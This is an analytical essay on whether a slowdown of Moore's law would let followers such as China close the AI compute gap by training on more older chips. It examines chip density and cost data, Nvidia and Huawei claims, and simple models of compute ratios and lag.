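# Whether a slowdown of Moore's law would let holders of older chips catch up in AI by training on more of them

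## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (the microscopic switches that do its computing) doubles about every two years. For most of the law's history the cost of each transistor fell too, so whoever bought the newest chips got the fastest and cheapest computing. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI models by running very large calculations on thousands of chips at once. Some engineers, executives and officials think a slowdown of Moore's law would help developers who cannot get the newest chips. They reason that once new chips stop improving quickly, these developers can make up the difference by running many more older chips in parallel.

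China is the main real example of a follower, which must work with older or weaker chips while the leader has the newest. Its chipmakers have had no access since 2019 to the machines that print the densest chips, according to a Reuters report that Inside Retail carried in May 2026. US rules also bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips ready-made, as Lim (2025) noted in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*. Even so, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, according to Blablová and Rahman in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

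### Chips, clusters and compute

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Chipmakers achieve the doublings through successive generations of manufacturing, called process nodes, which they name by length, such as 7 nanometres (nm), 5 nm and 3 nm. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area, though no part of a 3 nm chip has to measure 3 nm. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 91 million transistors on a square millimetre at 7 nm and about 216 million with a later version of its 3 nm process, according to *China Chips and Moore's Law*, a 2023 Stratechery article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson.

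The densest nodes need EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines, which cost around $150 million each. TSMC reached 7 nm with older deep ultraviolet machines, which China has in quantity, and SMIC, China's top chipmaker, has done the same. From 5 nm on, TSMC needed EUV. People therefore often use "7 nm" as shorthand for what China can make.

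Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s: a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is how many of them the chip does per second. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model, and the set of connected chips that carries it out is a cluster. How much computing a run gets is a product of four things:

aggregate compute = number of chips × speed of each × utilisation × time

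Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It always falls short of 100%, largely because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. That data comes either from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory right beside the processor, or from other chips over the interconnect, the links between them, which engineers describe by bandwidth (data per second) and latency (delay). *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) counts memory and high-bandwidth links, along with advances in chip fabrication, as essential to more computing power. American regulators have used this dependence on data transfer in limiting chip sales to China. Their 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China the A800, a version of its A100 whose links carried a third less data per second. Thompson expected such chips to spend more of their time waiting for data, which would make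 AI development slower and more expensive without stopping it.

Older chips are appealing because, under the formula, a follower can make up for their lower speed by using more of them or training for longer. Suppose the leader trains on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and the follower's chips are a third as fast. At equal utilisation, the follower needs 300,000 chips to finish in the same time. If poorer memory and links reduce its utilisation to 30%, it needs 400,000. With only 100,000 chips at that utilisation, training would take four times as long.

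### Five premises and two claims

Laid out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The leader's newest chips improve more slowly than they used to.
2. A training run divides into pieces that many chips can work on at the same time.
3. Packaging (joining several pieces of silicon into one unit) and fast networks can keep a large number of weaker chips busy.
4. The follower can obtain enough chips, electricity and money.
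5. What a model can do depends on the aggregate compute behind it, so that equal compute buys roughly equal models.

The idea of dividing work among chips comes from computer graphics, which Nvidia first designed its processors to handle. In Thompson's example, 1,024 small processing units each draw 1/1,024 of the picture on a screen, and 2,048 units draw it twice as fast. Programmers call such work "embarrassingly parallel", and Thompson applies the term to AI as well. It fits AI a little less well, because chips that train a single model have to exchange results repeatedly, whereas one patch of a screen hardly depends on its neighbour. This is why he has to add immediately that AI chips need fast links.

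The list contains two different claims, and people who make the argument often shift between them. The substitution claim is that more chips can replace better chips today, which depends on everything in the list except the slowing of Moore's law. The slowdown claim is that the follower's disadvantage shrinks over time because the leader's chips are running out of room to improve.

Substituting more old chips for new ones can work well while Moore's law continues at full pace, but it gets more expensive. If one new chip does the work of three old ones and new chips double in speed every two years, a follower whose own chips don't improve needs six old chips per new one after two years and twelve after four. A rich enough follower could pay for that, at least for a while. The slowdown claim can hold even if nobody ever builds a good cluster of weak chips, because the leader's chips stop improving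 and the follower eventually learns to make the same chip.

"Catching up" is also ambiguous. It can mean making individual chips as fast as the leader's, having as much total compute, or building models that are as capable. A follower might match the leader's total compute with inferior chips and a large electricity bill. A developer with less compute may still match a model by finding better algorithms or by reaching the same level a year later, and a developer with equal compute may waste it. Much of the public disagreement comes from people using the term to mean different things.

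### The slowdown claim

The argument's earliest advocates were talking about chips. Chiang Shang-yi, who once ran research and development at TSMC, said in 2017 that China could strengthen its position after Moore's law (Chu and Shen, *China could enhance its position in post-Moore's Law era*). He repeated the point in 2023 in Nikkei Asia's *The great nanometer chip race*, where the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson explained that others catch up once the fastest runner can't run any faster. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) declared the law dead, arguing that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than the density of transistors on it.

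Chinese officials were paying attention to the idea by 2021. That year, vice-premier Liu He gathered technology officials to discuss, among other things, disruptive chip technologies for a world after Moore's law, according to South China Morning Post's *Can China innovate itself into a lead in the chip industry*. Wu Hanming of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told a conference in Nanjing that annual growth in chip performance had fallen from 57% in 2002 to only 3% in 2021, as Deng reported in *China must pursue chip assembly, packaging breakthroughs to catch up*. The most sensible doubt, raised around the same time, is that an equal start alone is not a reason to expect China to win. Stewart Randall, a consultant at Intralink, agreed in TechNode's *China hopes for post-Moore fresh start for semiconductors* (2021) that everyone would start from the same point, but he could name no specific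 area in which China had an advantage.

The most prominent recent version comes from He Tingbo, who runs the semiconductor business of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company that designs the country's best-known AI chips. In May 2026 she told the People's Daily that Moore's law would hit a physical "wall" within the next decade (published in English as Global Times, *Huawei semiconductor chief He Tingbo interviewed by People's Daily*, 2026). She said sanctions had merely brought Huawei to the wall before its peers, forcing it to look for another route first. Huawei's route is to design chips so that signals take less time to travel, partly by stacking circuits. She promised that "the gap will not widen" between this approach and the conventional one. In her paper *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, she adds an economic argument that returns from shrinking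 transistors have flattened and the cost per transistor at the most advanced nodes no longer falls.

He has chips to sell, and a customer who believes that Nvidia is about to stall has one less reason to wait for Nvidia's chips. Her forecast about the gap also includes no measure of it. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Reuters, in the report that Inside Retail carried, that Huawei had so far offered nothing concrete for outsiders to verify or benchmark.

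Her colleague Liao Heng, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, was bolder in an interview aired in July 2026, saying that Nvidia cannot keep adding silicon and memory to its chips forever and that "an avalanche" will follow once the industry crosses the physical limit. China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026), which reported the remark, also noted that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have roadmaps stretching years ahead.

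A different argument that time favours China is that it would have years to build up an industry, whether or not progress in US chips slows. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis summed it up on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in March 2026: "Fast timelines, US wins, long timelines, China wins." He admitted straight afterwards that he did not know what counts as fast.

### The substitution claim

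Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, gave the best-known statement of the argument in June 2025, on the front page of the People's Daily. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, translated and annotated the interview. Ren conceded that Huawei's single chips were "still one generation behind the US" and said that the company used "cluster computing to compensate for single chips". Later he went further, saying that with stacking and clustering, "our computing outcomes match the state of the art". The two statements are compatible if the concession is about single chips and the later claim is about aggregate compute, but Ren did not draw that distinction, and Schneider remarks on the clash between them.

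Ren has reason to sound confident, because Huawei wants customers. But Huawei also gains if Washington thinks it is weak because, as Schneider notes, an American government that underrates Huawei and SMIC may see less to lose in relaxing its controls or enforcing them loosely. US and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London the week of the interview. In 2025 Ren had emphasized using more chips, but by July 2026 he was praising Huawei's new approach to designing better ones as crucial for survival and a way to advance without EUV, according to Cao (2026) in *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law*.

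Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has made the case more forcefully than anyone at Huawei. In the April 2026 podcast episode *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether selling AI chips to China endangered American security. Huang answered that China hardly needed them. He said that AI is a parallel computing problem and that China has abundant energy and empty data centres that already have power, so it could "just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm", using four or ten times as many. A country with free electricity does not need to care how much work a chip does per watt. He added that 7 nm chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that, by his account, developers used to train most of today's models.

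Patel, who has no chips to sell and said that he was playing devil's advocate, raised several objections:

- China produces about a tenth of the FLOPs that the United States has, by estimates he cited, because without EUV it is stuck at 7 nm.
- The follower has to manufacture the extra chips, and both SMIC's output and the supply of memory may fall short. Huang replied that Huawei had shipped "millions" and that China had plenty of logic chips and of HBM2, an older generation of memory.
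- Older memory can mean close to ten times less bandwidth, and bandwidth is often the bottleneck. Huang's answer was that Huawei is a networking company and can join chips together, as Nvidia does in the NVL72, a rack of 72 linked processors.
- The gap between nodes will grow, since Nvidia is moving to 3 nm, then 2 nm and 1.6 nm. Huang denied that China would stay at 7 nm.

Huang's case is weak on the chip itself. Patel said Huawei's 910C has a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation chip. Huang did not dispute the figure and said that the Chinese "use twice as many", which would be too few if the 910C has only a third of the performance. Hopper chips are also made on a more advanced process than 7 nm. Stratechery says Nvidia's H800, a Hopper chip with slower links, is made on a 5 nm-class process that uses EUV.

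Huang's reply about nodes also raises a problem for the slowdown claim. He said transistors improved by only about 75% in the three years between Hopper and its successor Blackwell, while the whole system became 50 times better through architecture, networking and software. The figure of 50 comes from Nvidia, which sells these systems, but if it is roughly right, the leader can keep pulling ahead long after its transistors have stopped shrinking. The leader can also fall back on older factories. Patel asked whether Nvidia would return to 7 nm if newer capacity ran short. Huang said the engineering cost made that pointless for now, but that he would do it "in a heartbeat" if capacity never grew again.

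The two men disagreed less about the model than their tone suggests. Patel said China could eventually train something like Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. He worried about who would get there first, because American companies use even a month's lead to repair their software, and about how many copies they could run, because a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang thinks China has already passed a threshold, while Patel thinks there is no threshold and every additional chip helps. Both can be right about the facts and still reach opposite conclusions about exports.

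Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, so it benefits from the claim that China has enough chips anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called the claim flatly false, arguing that if China had all the chips it needed, its powered data centres would not stand empty and its AI companies would not be short of compute. Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, also noted that Huang said in the same conversation that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, a far larger gap than the tenfold one Patel had proposed. The objection about idle data centres is hard to answer, because spare electricity with no chips to use it suggests a shortage of chips, which running more chips in parallel cannot fix.

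### Thompson's condition

In 2023, just after the United States tightened its export controls on chips, Thompson argued that the policy makes sense only if Moore's law continues. The controls do little harm to China at first, because the best chips at that point are not far beyond what it already has. The harm grows over five or ten years, as the leader moves to much faster and cheaper chips while a follower without EUV stays where it was. He added that the policy also depends on AI needing scale as well as fast chips, so that a disadvantage per chip multiplies across a whole cluster. Thompson sells analysis, not chips, but he sympathized with the American aim. He thought AI was the military application that should concern the United States most, and he was glad that Moore's law was apparently back on course at 3 nm.

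The defensible part of the slowdown claim is the reverse of his condition. If the leader's chips stop improving, the controls stop adding to the leader's advantage each year, and the gap in chips would stop growing. To close it, the follower would still have to improve its own chips or build more of them than the leader, which can also increase its production.

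## How far has Moore's law slowed, and how much did AI chips depend on it?

Thompson's condition depends on how fast the leader's chips improve. A new process node can improve them by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, making each transistor cheaper, cutting the energy each operation uses and packing on-chip memory more tightly. These gains slowed at different times. Shrinking transistors stopped saving energy automatically in the mid-2000s, the fall in cost per transistor weakened after about 2011, and density kept growing at a steady pace until 2023.

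### Density and cost

The table extends the TSMC series that Thompson published in 2023. His series ends with N3E, the version of the 3 nm process that TSMC kept.

| Node | Year | Million transistors per mm² | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 3.4 | $1,650 | $6.87 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 5.6 | $1,937 | $4.89 |
| 40 nm | 2008 | 9.8 | $2,274 | $3.28 |
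| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 52.5 | $5,992 | $1.61 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |
| 3 nm (N3E) at 2025 prices | 2025 | 215.6 | $25,000–27,000 | $1.64–1.77 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | about 248 | $30,000 | about $1.71 |

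Thompson wrote in Stratechery that transistor density doubled every two years until about a decade ago and every three years since. But his own figures for TSMC, which he calls approximate for the older nodes, show a doubling about every three years throughout. Growth slowed at 2 nm, which fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area than 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. At that pace a doubling would take about ten years, though one node is too few to establish a trend.

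The price per transistor fell by almost two-thirds between 2004 and 2011, and by less than half over the next twelve years. It rose slightly at 20 nm, when TSMC began printing each layer in two passes, and by 20% at 5 nm, when TSMC had to pay for EUV machines. Both times the price fell again at the next node, and in 2023 Thompson expected the decline to continue at 2 nm.

Prices since then do not support him. TechNode (2025) reported in October that TSMC had set the price of a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000, against $25,000 to $27,000 for 3 nm. The price rises by about as much as the density, so a transistor costs roughly the same at either node. Press reports put the price for later nodes at up to $45,000 a wafer. TechNode (2025) gave that figure for 1.4 nm in June, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gave it for 1.6 nm. At that price, a wafer would need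 50% more transistors than a 2 nm wafer to keep the cost per transistor the same. None of these prices comes from TSMC itself.

Other estimates show less progress. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk cited figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, which show that the cost of a transistor stopped falling at 28 nm and had risen to $2.16 at 3 nm. If that is also a price per billion, it is well above Thompson's $1.31. Thompson's figures are low partly because he divides the price of a wafer by all the transistors that would fit on it, as if every chip worked and cost nothing to design. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a 3 nm transistor costs half as much as a 12 nm one but only 4% less than a 5 nm one. He Tingbo's claim that the cost no longer falls at the most advanced nodes is therefore about right at present. TSMC is still expanding,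 however. The chip blog Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reported from the company's 2026 symposium that TSMC was aiming for about 45% more 2 nm wafers in the first year than it made at 3 nm.

### Energy and memory

A transistor that is no cheaper may still be worth buying if it uses less energy. For decades shrinking brought that saving automatically, under a rule that engineers call Dennard scaling. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, traces it to a 1974 paper that Robert Dennard of IBM co-authored. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage:

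energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of *k* and lower its voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by a factor of *k*, so the energy per switch falls by *k*³. The smaller transistor can switch *k* times as often, so its power falls by *k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors fit into the same area, each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. Chipmakers therefore got more and faster transistors in the same area without using more power.

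This ended because the voltage could not keep falling. Below a certain voltage a transistor no longer turns off properly, and current leaks through it even when it is idle. If the voltage stays the same, a shrink by *k* cuts the energy per switch only by *k*. For a shrink that halves a transistor's area (*k* ≈ 1.4), the saving drops from about 65% to about 29%. Twice as many transistors at the same speed then give off 1.4 times as much heat, and faster switching would make it worse. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Asterisk notes, and designers have accepted hotter chips instead. Nvidia's top data-centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

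New nodes still save energy, which is a better reason than cost to move to 2 nm. TSMC's N2P, a later version of its 2 nm process, should be 36% more efficient than N3E at the same speed, or 18% faster at the same power, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*.

On-chip memory has gained less from recent nodes than arithmetic circuits have, because its cells are harder to shrink. This is a serious limit for AI chips, which save energy by keeping data close to where they use it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the energy used by arithmetic and by memory reads, based on figures for an old 45 nm process. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one such number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and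 640 from separate memory chips.

Off-chip memory has improved too, largely through HBM, but more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre chips, memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years. Chips therefore risk spending more time waiting for data, whatever node TSMC makes them on.

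### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Arithmetic speed grew so much faster than transistor density partly because chips gained specialised matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year across AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 62% a year for Nvidia's data-centre chips alone, but they count matrix units as part of the trend, whereas Rahman treats them as an additional improvement. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts the extra gain from moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units at a factor of ten. Without that gain, the speed of AI chips has grown at a rate a good deal closer to that of transistor density.

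In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a more detailed breakdown of the gains, explaining a thousandfold rise in the speed of a single chip over ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the breakdown to Blackwell, for a total gain of about 5,000 times in twelve years.

| Source of the gain | Up to Hopper | Up to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
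| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies instead of one | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Shorter numbers help so much because multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips have gone from 32 bits to 4. Matrix units save energy by doing more operations per instruction. Dally explained in a talk in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), that fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition themselves take only 1.5. Using one instruction for a whole small matrix multiplication spreads those 30 picojoules over 128 operations. The last row before the total reflects a simpler change. A Blackwell chip is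 two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the printing machines allow, joined so that software treats them as one.

Dally's breakdown is useful, but it overstates the gains and understates the share that came from shrinking transistors. It counts an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers, although 4-bit numbers are too coarse for some calculations. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing numbers of different lengths in "Huang's law", the popular name for the trend, and say it nearly doubles the estimate of progress. The factor for sparsity applies only if at least two of every four values in the data are zero. The table also describes peak speed for running a model, so it leaves out memory.

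The factor of three for smaller transistors also leaves out part of what shrinking contributed. Dally said in Singapore that he measured it as performance per watt, which reflects the energy savings. But density rose more than eightfold between 28 nm and 5 nm, and Nvidia used the extra room for matrix units and memory that would not all fit on a 28 nm chip of the same size. Shrinking therefore contributed to gains that Dally credits to design, and a leader whose transistors stopped shrinking would lose more than a factor of three over the next twelve years.

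Blackwell is the nearest thing to a test of how much chips can improve without smaller transistors. Dally lists Hopper at 5 nm and Blackwell at 4 nm, but TSMC's 4 nm process is a refined version of its 5 nm one. According to Blablová and Rahman's figures, Hopper's H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and Blackwell's B200 performs 2,250 trillion, or 2.3 times as many. Since the B200 has two dies, each is only about 14% faster than the H100. Power rose from 700 to 1,000 watts, so the work done per joule improved by 59% in two years. At the usual rate, as given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it would have improved by 96%. Nvidia kept improving its chips without a new node, but mostly by using more silicon and power in each one.

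Despite the slowdown in transistor improvements, buyers of AI chips still got much more performance for their money through 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It measures performance as operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, so that switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress by itself. Nearly all of the growth came after mid-2024, when Blackwell chips took over sales. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product, offered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the later GB300 offered 2.33 times as much. These figures use peak speeds and sale prices, and Nvidia's prices do not closely follow its costs because its margins are high.

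### A 12 nm design against Nvidia's chips

If design matters so much, a follower might do well by designing better chips for an old node. *Defying Moore* tests this for 12 nm in two steps. It first asks how much faster the same design would run at 3 nm, using a model that divides a program's running time into three parts. Arithmetic speeds up with the node, by a factor of 14.5 from 12 nm to 3 nm. Time spent moving data to and from memory does not change, because a chipmaker can attach the same memory to an old chip. Many small operations that cannot keep the chip busy speed up modestly, by roughly 2.6 in the middle case. For language models the article assumes shares of 64%, 26% and 10%:

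speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of shrinking thus make the chip 2.9 times as fast, compared with the traditional gain of eight times given in the article. From 7 nm to 3 nm the gain is only 1.45 times. Even infinitely fast arithmetic could not raise the 2.9 figure far above four, because the 26% spent on memory would remain. The researchers checked the model against the measured advantage of Nvidia's 7 nm A100 over its 12 nm predecessor, the V100. The model overestimated the A100's advantage on five of six tasks and matched it on the other, so it does not seem to understate the advantage of newer nodes.

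The weak point for a follower is the assumption about memory, which holds only if the follower can buy memory as fast as the leader's. The B200 moves 8 terabytes a second to and from its memory, while the 910C, Huawei's best chip in Blablová and Rahman's comparison, moves 3.2. For work limited mainly by memory speed, the follower would lose about a factor of 2.5, which the 1.45 does not include.

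The article then compares Galileo, a 12 nm design specialised for AI, with Nvidia's chips on a standard set of AI tasks. Galileo omits circuits that AI does not need and moves data between its cores more efficiently. One version has about the same peak arithmetic speed as the A100 but was 2.2 times as fast in training on average, with six times the power efficiency and a smaller die. A larger version was 1.1 times as fast in training as the 5 nm H100.

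Nobody has built Galileo, however. The researchers compared a simulation of it with figures from real Nvidia chips, which favors Galileo because real chips come with unfinished software and unexpected delays. They also used the 350-watt version of the H100, which performs 756 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 989 trillion for the 700-watt version. Galileo still did worse than this H100 at training BERT, an early language model. Of the tasks tested, this was the closest to what leading AI developers do. The article attributes the result to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers, which a 12 nm chip could also use. The study covers only single machines and not the links between them, which a follower with many weak chips would depend on heavily.

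I take this to mean that a good design can make up for being a node or two behind on some tasks, if the memory is equal. That doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up, because the leader can build the same design at 3 nm and have both advantages.

### Is a 7 nm chip "essentially Hopper"?

Huang misstated the node, since Hopper is a 5 nm chip. Nvidia's 7 nm chip was Hopper's predecessor, the A100, which performs 312 trillion FLOP/s at 400 watts, according to Blablová and Rahman. The Hopper H100 is more than three times as fast and performs 1.8 times as many FLOP per joule.

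*Defying Moore* estimates from a model that moving from 7 nm to 5 nm brings only a 1.3-fold gain for language models, so most of Hopper's lead over the A100 came from design, faster memory and a larger power supply. A newly designed 7 nm chip could therefore come much closer to Hopper than the A100 did. Huawei's 910C, one such chip, joins two processor dies in one package and on paper reaches 752 trillion FLOP/s, about three-quarters of the H100's speed. In DeepSeek's tests, Blablová and Rahman report, it reached about 60% of the H100's speed. A 7 nm chip can thus get within a factor of two of Hopper, but it needs more silicon to do so.

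### What design can still do, and for whom

The leader can still improve its chips after transistors stop shrinking, though some of the largest sources of gains in Dally's table are nearly used up. Dally said in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that instruction overhead in Nvidia's current chips is down to about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic. Removing all of it would therefore save only about a tenth. Numbers have gone from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such improvements can continue. Dally is more hopeful and expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving data less, but he gives no date. The leader can also add more dies for as long as customers pay for them, but once transistors stop getting cheaper, twice the silicon costs about twice as much to make.

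Competitors can copy many of these designs. Nvidia introduced matrix units in 2017, and AMD followed in 2020 and Intel in 2022. In the peak figures that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, AMD's best chip was a fifth as fast as Nvidia's on 16-bit numbers in 2017 and 12% faster in 2025. But catching up took AMD eight years, and Nvidia still dominated the market, partly because its software is better.

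Chinese designers have claimed something similar. In 2022 the company Biren announced the BR100, which it said could reach 1,024 trillion FLOP/s, slightly more than the H100. Biren had planned to have TSMC make the chip, but US restrictions cut off the supply of wafers before it reached large-scale production.

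## Would a slowdown shrink the gap or only stop it growing?

If the leader's chips improved more slowly, a follower stuck at one node would still fall further behind in chips. The gap would stop growing only if the leader's chips stopped improving altogether. A simple model gives the size of these effects. It treats the speed of the leader's chips separately from their number, which the leader can keep increasing whatever happens to Moore's law.

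### The ratio of compute

For training runs of equal length, the leader's advantage in aggregate compute is

R = chip count ratio × chip speed ratio × utilisation ratio

where each ratio is the leader's figure divided by the follower's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, gives some rough values. It estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which implies a speed ratio of about three. It also puts America's total compute at roughly ten times China's, though its own chart gives the two countries 77% and 12%, which is closer to six times. Suppose, then, that R is ten, because the leader's chips are three times as fast and 3.3 times as numerous and both sides reach the same utilisation.

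If leading chips get faster by a factor of *g* each year and the follower trails by *k* years, the speed ratio is *g*^*k*. For a follower five years behind, the ratio is about 3.1 if chips improve by 25% a year, but only 1.6 if they improve by 10%. At the 36% a year that Rahman found for 16-bit speed, a threefold gap equals 3.6 years, which fits RAND's estimate that Huawei's chips are about four years behind.

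The fall from 3.1 to 1.6 assumes that the follower keeps advancing, because the formula holds *k* fixed. The fall also takes time, because the ratio reflects the leader's progress over the last *k* years. Two years into the slowdown, the ratio is still about 2.4, because three of the years it covers came before the slowdown.

A slowdown is also hard to recognise while it is happening, because chips improve in jumps. In Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. That could have been mistaken for the end of progress, but growth picked up again with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

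### Three cases

In the most hopeful case for the follower, its chips keep improving by 25% a year after the leader's have stalled, and a threefold gap in speed closes in about five years. If the leader only slows to 10% a year, closing the gap takes between eight and nine years. Hutcheson described this race, but it requires that the follower can advance its chips the way the leader did. For China, that would take EUV machines it cannot buy, and a slowdown at 2 nm does not change that.

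Suppose the follower's chips stay at the same speed and the leader's start out three times as fast. After five years, the leader's chips would be about nine times as fast if they improved by 25% a year, and about five times as fast if they improved by 10%. The follower would therefore need far fewer extra chips to keep up under a slowdown, but it would still need more every year. It could close part of the gap by copying the leader's existing designs, but not by using designs that are new to both sides.

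When both sides' chips stop improving, the leader's chips stay three times as fast as the follower's. To match the leader's computing power, the follower then needs three times as many chips, plus more to make up for any utilisation it loses, so the outcome depends on how many chips each side has. At best, He Tingbo's promise that "the gap will not widen" means that the speed ratio stays fixed, which is a much weaker claim than that the follower will catch up.

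### How much time a ratio is worth

A ratio of compute can be converted into time. Suppose the compute of the leader's largest training runs grows by a factor of *G* each year. If the leader now uses an amount *C*, the follower has *C*/*R*. The leader had that much at the point in the past when its own compute was smaller by a factor of *R*, so *G*^lag = *R*, and

lag = ln *R* / ln *G*

With a tenfold deficit, the follower is 1.4 years behind if frontier compute grows fivefold a year and 3.3 years behind if it only doubles. So if a slowdown of Moore's law lowers *G* and leaves *R* unchanged, the same deficit puts the follower more years behind. If *G* dropped from five to two for both sides, the lag would rise gradually and reach 3.3 years only 3.3 years after the drop, because the leader made its recent gains at the old pace.

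The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, so a longer lag does not make its models weaker relative to the leader's at any given moment. The leader stays longer at each level. Whether the lag or the compute ratio matters depends on the concern. If the concern is who gets a dangerous model first, as it partly was for Dwarkesh Patel, extra time is useful even if the ratio never changes.

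The formula covers only compute, and a developer's models can catch up sooner or later than its compute does. The result also depends on whose compute goes into *R*. RAND notes that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with less in total can still put enough into one important project. Suppose the leader's largest training run takes 5% of its compute. A follower with a tenth as much compute could match that run by using half of its own. If the leader then doubled the share, the follower would need all of its chips to train one model, with none left to serve customers or try out new ideas.

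### Where the growth in training compute comes from

How far *G* would fall depends on how much of it comes from better chips. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute for 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, which is more than the product of the three factors because each series is missing data for different models. Because the factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

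Moore's law doesn't account for all of that quarter. Epoch AI used each chip's speed in the number format of the training run, so switching to a format with fewer bits counts as faster hardware. If chip speed had stood still and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown about threefold a year instead of 4.2-fold. A tenfold compute deficit would then have equaled 2.1 years of growth instead of 1.6.

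More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year and the growth in training cost at 3.5-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 (5 divided by 3.5) comes from cheaper computing. Most of the growth therefore comes from spending, and if computing stopped getting cheaper while spending kept growing as before, *G* would fall from 5 to about 3.5.

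Growth in total computing capacity depends more on better chips than growth in single training runs does. According to the same page, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. If these rates are comparable, improved performance per dollar accounts for over two-fifths of the growth, and without it capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year. A tenfold deficit in total capacity would then equal 4.4 years of growth instead of 2.5. This calculation is rough because the two rates cover slightly different periods.

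#### Longer runs

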